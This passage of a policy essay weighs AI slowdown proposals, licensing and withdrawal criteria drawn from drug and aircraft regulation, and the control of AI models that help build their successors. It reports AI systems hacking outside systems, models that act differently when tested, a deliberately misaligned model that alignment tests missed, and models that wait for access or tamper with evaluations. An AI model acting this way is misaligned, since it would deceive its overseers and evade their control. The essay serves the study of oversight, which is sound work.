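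In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also thought that a swarm as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

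Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Current models can do both, and he thinks a delay that gave researchers an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the chance of a serious failure.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

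Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. This could fix a weakness in AI companies' existing policies, under which outsiders learn mostly what the companies decide to tell them.

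In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period could serve two purposes. One is to limit speed, which doesn't require the company to show anything. If building a new generation takes six months, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait quadruples it. The delay therefore has the greatest effect when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei most wants one.

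The other purpose is to learn whether the model is safe to use. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Ninety days is enough for many tests, but a clean record over that period says little about rare events. Suppose a model would attempt serious sabotage about once a year at its normal level of use. The chance of seeing no attempt in 90 days is:

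e^(−90/365) ≈ 78%

Running ten times as many copies under close supervision would cut this to about 8%, so the amount of monitored work matters more than the number of days. Even then, the model might behave differently under supervision than without it. A wait that ends on a fixed date is also a weak gate. It would be a stronger one if it lasted until evaluators had answered a stated question, such as whether monitors catch models that researchers have trained to sabotage their work.

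According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour. The suspicion is reasonable, because embedded evaluators and a three-month delay would burden a new competitor more than a large company, and a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a leaked prospectus laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion.

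In Amodei's defence, the wait would apply to much stronger models, so it would constrain the leading companies most. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed his September call, and they would be unlikely to want a rule that helped only Anthropic. But they might all gain from a rule that kept out newcomers. Examining a law's terms is more useful than guessing at motives. A law would be much harder to use against competitors if it exempted small developers and let someone other than the company choose its evaluators.

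### Proceeding and correcting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital needs years to test products based on it, retrain staff and rearrange its work. They think this slow adoption will give people time to notice and fix problems, and that people can keep control of capable systems with familiar methods, such as auditing, monitoring and restricting what each system can access.

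They would rather build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, than restrict who may have powerful models. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into revealing passwords. A model that helps write a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish a criminal from an honest marketer, so email filters and secure logins are better places to stop the attack. They add that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if one of those few failed.

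Under this approach, development goes ahead by default, and people who want to restrict it must justify doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy, because neither past cases nor an accepted theory supports them. They prefer measures that would help under many forecasts, such as better reporting of AI failures.

This argument is strong for dangers that spread through ordinary use. It is weaker for a model inside the company that made it, because the company can immediately use the model for its own research, without the years of adaptation that a hospital needs. The attacks on outside systems in 2026 came from AI companies' own models, not from slow adoption in the wider economy. Supporters can answer that the companies noticed these failures, tightened their security and resumed work, as they should. Whether this keeps working depends on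 whether the next failures also stay small.

The White House chose a version of this approach on 29 September 2026, when executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
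2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord covers companies beyond the most cautious ones, and its signatories did not have to wait for Congress to act. Its fourth layer could also address a real failure. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety staff would have been more likely to learn of those warnings.

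But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The auditors check whether a company's controls work, but the company decides how much risk to accept. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks described it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

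### Who has to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

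The court requirement almost reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue strongly that their models will not cause a catastrophe. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators have studied a new model for three months and still can't tell whether it would sabotage the training of its successor:

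| Rule | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | If the successor would be a superintelligence, the ban on building it continues |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | The company may not pass the next limit until it shows adequate safeguards |
| Amodei's November plan | The company may proceed after the wait unless the government blocks it |
| Leaked bill | The company may proceed unless the government proves its case in court |
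| White House accord | The company decides, and its board committee oversees the response |
| Normal technology | The company proceeds by default, with monitoring and limits on the model's access |

There is a good argument for making the government go to court to block a model. An official who could block one without evidence might do so to punish a company for its politics or to protect a competitor, and a judge would make this harder. But the word "imminent" is a better fit for a model that is about to help someone make a weapon than for one that might pass hidden flaws to its successors, because the harm from those flaws could be years away when the government has to act. The government would also depend on the company for most of its evidence unless evaluators were already working inside.

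## Which criteria from drugs and structures carry over to advanced AI, and which fail?

Under licensing, an agency would have to approve a model before its release, and the company would bear the burden of proof, as drug companies do with the FDA. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, lists Altman and Amodei among the people who had publicly backed the idea. Whether licensing would work depends on how closely AI resembles the products such agencies already judge.

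### Where FDA-style approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison between drugs and AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product and then to veto the release based on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test carefully. Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they will need its approval for their next product.

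Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits this system poorly in several ways. The first difficulty is defining the product. Everyone in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so the FDA can combine their results. But customers can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about another.

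The harms of frontier AI are also much more uncertain than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know where to look for most kinds of damage, for example in the liver, and have statistical methods for estimating how likely it is. Nobody has a complete list of the harms frontier AI could cause, or reliable probabilities for many of the known ones. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly try what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

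Harm from AI can also spread beyond the people who use it. A drug that damages the liver harms the patient who takes it, but a dangerous model built in one country can affect people everywhere. Strict rules in the United States would therefore give limited protection if companies could move to a country with weak ones.

Finally, a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Few people would want to steal a failed drug, but thieves might well want an unreleased model, so a regulator may need to approve the training run or the data centre as well as the release.

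The most serious obstacles, according to Carpenter and Ezell, are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval depends on. They don't conclude that approval is impossible. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, and those companies would find it hard to hide.

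Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug approval took decades to develop. The 1906 US drug law let the government act against bad products only after they were on sale, and Congress added requirements for safety and effectiveness later, as the science of clinical trials improved. Regulators might learn from lighter AI rules in the same way, for example by collecting accident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this may not work for the most severe risks, because society might not recover from the first disaster.

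The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, gathered experts on drugs and AI to discuss the same question. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that many answered "No, at least not in that exact form". They thought approval would work best for particular applications. A regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool finds tumours, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to check.

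The institute also argues that AI policy has focused on harm and neglected whether products work. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against benefits the company has demonstrated. An AI regulator that tested only for harms would be weighing them against benefits the company had merely claimed.

Focusing on applications makes sense for judging benefits, but a model can sabotage its developer's research, or someone can steal its weights, before anyone has built an application with it.

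### A licence based on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft in the United States. Its licensing process would have six main steps:

1. A company reports how much computing power it plans to use. Anything above 10²⁶ calculations needs a licence.
2. Before training, the company predicts the model's abilities at several points in the run and shows that its security and safeguards match them.
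3. During training, the company tests the model at those points. If the model is far more capable than predicted, the regulator can stop the run.
4. The regulator lists what the company must demonstrate before release, and the company plans a test for each item.
5. The company runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. The company may not know which ones.
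6. The licence covers only stated uses. Inspections and accident reports continue, and the regulator can revoke the licence.

The second and third steps are the most original, because they test the developer's understanding as well as its model. A developer that repeatedly fails to predict what its models can do doesn't have a mature safety theory, even if its other test results are good. Predicting a model's abilities accurately would still not show how the model will use them.

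*Certified Safe* also grades the problems with its own plan and calls the most serious ones "deep". One of these is how to write a complete list of requirements. US rules for large aircraft contain thousands of conditions, and the FAA still added 32 special ones for the Airbus A380. Regulators have far less experience with AI than with aircraft, so they are more likely to leave out a danger.

A fixed limit on computing power is another serious problem, because it would let increasingly capable models through without a licence. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion weights, but by late 2023 one with 7 billion could outperform it on a standard test. The regulator would also struggle to detect a company that secretly used an unapproved model internally.

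### Six conditions

The criteria from drugs and structures rely on conditions that AI meets only in part:

| Condition | Drugs | Structures | Frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There are many similar units | Thousands of patients take the same pill | Buildings differ, but they share types of beams and connections | Copies are identical, but there are few separate models |
| Harm is limited and visible | Usually limited to the patient | Usually limited to one site | Harm can spread or stay hidden |
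| The product stays the same | Yes | Mostly | Companies often change models and their tools |
| The subject does not react to being tested | The drug doesn't, though patients can | Yes | Some models recognise tests |
| Evidence arrives before the next version | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| The decider has no stake | Mostly, though companies pay fees to the FDA | Mostly, though industry proposes many changes | No, the company normally decides |

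Patients in a drug trial often feel better because they expect to. Investigators therefore give the comparison group an identical-looking placebo, so that both groups have the same expectations. This method doesn't work for a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it, because the tests then don't show how it behaves at other times.

Volkswagen put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* recounts how the company gave regulators technical-sounding excuses until an employee defied instructions and told them the truth in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had designed the deception, so someone at the company could reveal it, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at its developer intending or knowing it.

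### Growing exposure and randomised comparison

Drug trials start with a few dozen people and add more as evidence accumulates. This gradual expansion carries over to AI if the rule limits what a model may do as well as how many people use it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests letting a model work alongside existing staff at first, with nobody acting on its answers. Later, a small group can use it in real work, under stopping rules the organisation set in advance.

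Starting with a small release limits the damage only if harm grows with use. A model that occasionally gives dangerous medical answers will give about a hundredth as many if the company releases it to only 1% of its customers. If the danger is a cyberattack that a single copy could carry out, a smaller release makes the attack less likely on any given day but doesn't reduce the damage it would do.

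Randomised comparison carries over, with changes, to questions about what people do with AI. A trial can show that doctors diagnose better with an AI system even if nobody understands how the system works, just as trials can support a drug with an unknown mechanism. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that such a trial supports only the combination of model, doctors and working routine it tested, so it doesn't show that the model would be safe alone.

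The design also needs changes because "AI is not a pill", as *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) puts it. A surgeon who sometimes operates with an AI system may apply what they learned from it when operating without it, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Randomising surgeons or hospitals instead of patients reduces this problem. People in the comparison group may also use AI without permission, or the company may update the model during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring what participants use and using one version of the model throughout.

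Under the same guidelines, a new claim of cause and effect should rest on a result that chance alone would produce less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. This stricter standard is sensible when a company has to prove a benefit, but it can backfire in a trial of misuse, where researchers are looking for a harm and the company gains if they don't find one. Under it, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have had about an 11% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, down from about 36% under the usual standard.

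A safety rule should therefore require evidence that the added risk is below a limit set in advance. Drug researchers already do this when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, and they require the whole plausible range of results to fall within the limit. If AI companies had to show that their models less than doubled novices' chance of success, Hong's trial would not have been enough, because its plausible range for a typical task reached 2.6 times.

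*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe in detail how people work with AI instead of using formal statistical tests. One reason it gives is that these studies do not currently settle yes-or-no decisions. Detailed descriptions would help developers improve their safeguards, but a gate requires a yes-or-no decision.

### Surrogate endpoints

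Capability tests are also surrogate endpoints, and whether they predict the real danger is as uncertain as it was for the surrogates used for many cancer drugs. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares misuse studies, including one in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. Hong's laboratory trial found no significant difference on its core tasks, although both studies included Claude Opus 4 among their models. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed, but a company could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which surrogate it chose.

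Surrogate measures carry over if a bad score can trigger safeguards but a good score cannot remove them without further evidence. A false alarm then leads to unnecessary precautions, which is usually a much smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining quick tests with rigorous human studies of the most serious scenarios, and those studies could provide that further evidence.

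A cancer trial can eventually confirm a drug's benefit by counting how many patients lived longer. Researchers studying AI can't wait for a biological attack and count the victims, so they can confirm only an earlier step, such as whether novices can do the laboratory work.

Someone also has to make sure companies finish these studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. In five years, an AI company may replace its best model many times.

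### Margins and reliability targets

Safety margins carry over when the danger comes from too much of something developers can measure. *Certified Safe* calls for a "safety buffer", meaning safeguards strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the company expects. A company can get a similar margin against theft by limiting how fast data can leave its computers.

These margins wear out quickly. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, safeguards built for a model twice as capable as today's would have no margin left after four months. A tenfold margin, the usual one for a first drug dose, would last about 13 months:

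log₂ 10 × 4 ≈ 13.3

A larger margin also wouldn't help against a danger that nobody has measured, as in the TGN1412 trial.

Reliability targets based on past practice fail for catastrophic AI risks. Even buildings that engineers trusted had weak connections, which the Northridge earthquake exposed, and AI companies have no comparable set of trusted systems to base targets on. Earlier models may not have caused a catastrophe because they were too weak to do so, so companies can't use their record to set targets for stronger models. The method can still work for everyday faults, such as wrong answers in customer service, which are common enough to measure.

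*Certified Safe* cites an FAA limit as an example of the precision regulators can demand in other fields: the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial rocket launch can't exceed 0.0001. The paper acknowledges that regulators can't reasonably expect such precision for AI. One alternative it mentions is a rule like Britain's for nuclear safety, which is to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but someone would still have to decide which risks are clearly unacceptable.

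### Tests, approval and withdrawal

Testing and peer review carry over to AI as a basis for approval when reviewers understand the danger. The committee that studied tall timber buildings could burn a furnished flat, publish the results and answer critics who raised a specific problem with the glue. AI reviewers can similarly check whether outsiders can get past a filter. But critics of an AI model may be unable to name the mechanism that worries them, which leaves the company with nothing specific to test.

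This makes a fixed checklist risky. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because an argument about one system in one setting should change as people learn more about it. *Certified Safe* prefers specific requirements but concedes that early ones may need to be broad while regulators have little experience. A sensible compromise is to use fixed tests for known weaknesses and, for everything else, to require an argument that reviewers can challenge.

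Independent approval carries over best because it depends more on who decides than on what the product is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually authorise the release of high-risk models based on independent tests. If the results were inadequate, the regulators could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

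Making the approver independent takes work. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work. An AI regulator might also have to test models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose products it oversees. If no good test is available, even an independent regulator can only refuse approval or make a judgement, although at least it has no product to sell.

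Withdrawal can work better for AI than it did for drugs. In 1937 an American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it, but more than 100 people died. An AI company can shut down a model on its own computers almost at once. The withdrawal criterion carries over if the company keeps control of every copy and names in advance the events that will make it withdraw the model. It fails once the company has published the model's weights or thieves have taken them.

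### The same criteria in two cases

A company might have two AI models. It plans to release the first gradually while running it on its own computers, and the main danger is that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. The second stays inside the company and helps build its successor, and the main danger is that it is misaligned.

| Criterion | Release with a risk of misuse | Internal model that builds its successor |
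| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing exposure | Carries over if hired attackers test each stage | Fails if the model can wait for more access |
| Randomised comparison | Carries over if changed | Fails for rare or hidden sabotage |
| Surrogate and confirmation | Carries over if changed | Fails, because no test reliably detects hidden aims |
| Safety margins | Carry over if the company renews them | Carry over for limits on access, but not for aims |
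| Targets from past practice | Fail | Fail |
| Test and peer review | Carries over if changed | Carries over if reviewers do not rely on the model |
| Independent approval | Carries over | Carries over if it comes before internal use |
| Withdrawal | Carries over while the company controls the weights | Fails unless the company can also undo the model's work |

### A staged release

The company might first give the misuse-prone model to vetted biologists, then to 1% of its customers, and finally to everyone. At each stage it would look for requests that get past its filters. It would also measure how often the filters block legitimate work, perhaps by randomly assigning users to slightly different versions.

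A small release is a poor way to find rare attackers. Suppose 20 of the company's future customers want to build a weapon. If it picks the first 1% at random, the chance that none of the 20 is among them is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

A quiet first month would therefore be very weak evidence that the filters can withstand attackers. To test that, the company needs to hire experts and give them enough time and money to try what a determined attacker would. The purpose of the early stages is then to check whether the filters work properly under ordinary use.

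Suppose the experts then find a trick that reliably gets weapons instructions from the model. A stopping rule set in advance would halt the release until the company had fixed the problem and the experts had tried again. An independent regulator could check the fix before the next stage. The company could also withdraw the model, though an attacker would keep anything already learned from it.

The criteria hold reasonably well here because the danger comes from people outside the company, and the filters are separate from the model's aims. Testers can describe the harm and try to cause its early steps in safe conditions. The company's staff and other software can then judge the results without trusting the model.

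### A model that helps build its successor

The second case is no longer purely hypothetical. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Pistillo and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, report that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

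Anthropic's monitoring software flagged about 100,000 records of its AI agents' activity each week, or one to two in every thousand. Staff read only about 50 of these, or roughly one in every one to two million records overall. The company can search many more records automatically, but it then relies on other AI systems to notice problems and summarise them.

If the company gave the internal model access gradually, starting with code that engineers check, it would catch careless mistakes. But a misaligned model that understood its situation could behave well until it had enough access to influence the successor's training, so good behaviour at each early stage would be weak evidence about its behaviour at the next. Limiting the number of human users would make little difference, because the model already runs in many copies inside the company.

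Randomised comparison is also hard to carry over to AI. Researchers could randomly assign coding tasks to the new model or an older one and compare how many flaws each produces. This would detect frequent sabotage, but by the 3/n bound, ruling out rare sabotage would take an enormous number of tasks. To measure the model's effect on its successor, researchers would have to train many successors, some with the model's help and some without. A company that can afford only one or two full training runs can't learn much from comparing them.

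The surrogate would be an alignment test, and the best evidence against relying on it comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish these models from the ones the company used. The internal model may also help write the tests or analyse their results, which would give it a chance to tamper with the evidence about itself and its successor.

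Withdrawal comes too late if the model has already passed on a flaw. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the one that built it. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a hidden flaw, and the flaw then persists. After ten generations, the chance that the latest model has one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Switching off the first flawed model would leave its successors unchanged. To make the work reversible, the company would need to keep earlier versions and detailed records of what each model contributed, and be willing to retrain from before the problem began. If it noticed the problem only after several generations, retraining could mean giving up years of progress.

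Independent approval is still useful, but an FDA-style rule would apply too late because the company never has to sell this model. The regulator would need to approve the model's internal use, or at least each major increase in its access. Carpenter and Ezell's worry about enforcement applies most strongly here, since outsiders cannot see a model that only employees use. Pistillo and colleagues want a common standard for reporting how much work, review and decision-making AI companies hand over to AI. This would give a regulator something to measure before it tried to set limits.

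The pressure against such a gate would also grow over time. Anthropic reported that Claude's sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, so removing all of that waiting would make them five times as fast. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, each human check takes up a larger share of the total time. The company notices that delay immediately but may never be able to observe a gain in safety.

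### The advantages of software

The strongest reply to these pessimistic verdicts is that researchers can study AI models in ways that doctors and engineers cannot study patients or structures. Drug investigators randomise patients because they cannot observe the same person both with and without the drug. AI researchers can make almost exactly this comparison by starting two identical copies of a model from the same point, changing one instruction and comparing the results. They can also run a million copies at once, save the model at each stage of its training, and examine its internal activity while it works.

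*Certified Safe* suggests that running large numbers of tests in a protected computer environment could partly make up for AI's lack of the decades of experience behind drug and aircraft rules. Some earlier evidence can also still be useful after a model changes. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes a way to reuse trial results for models that predict a patient's risk. If an old and a new model give the same output for a patient, that patient's result can count for both. If the models agreed on 90% of patients, researchers would mainly need new results for the other 10%.

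These advantages are large for dangers that appear entirely inside a computer. A company can let a model attack a copy of a real network, repair the copy, and repeat the same attack thousands of times. This makes tests of cyberattacks more like structural tests, and in some ways better, because engineers can repair the copy much faster than they can rebuild a collapsed bridge.

Being able to copy a model helps less when the danger lies outside the computer. Researchers can't rerun a novice's eight weeks in a laboratory, or a new technology's effects on a country, the way they can rerun a model. Copies also share the same flaws, so testing a million of them gives a great deal of evidence about that model but very little about the next. If one copy recognises the test environment, the others may too.

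The standard tests missed the misalignment in Hacker-Opus, which is a serious weakness in any rule that depends on them. But researchers discovered this weakness because they could build a model they knew was misaligned and see whether the tests caught it. A rule could require this check before accepting any alignment test as evidence. A test that passed the check might still miss kinds of misalignment nobody had thought to create, but one that failed would no longer count in favour of building.
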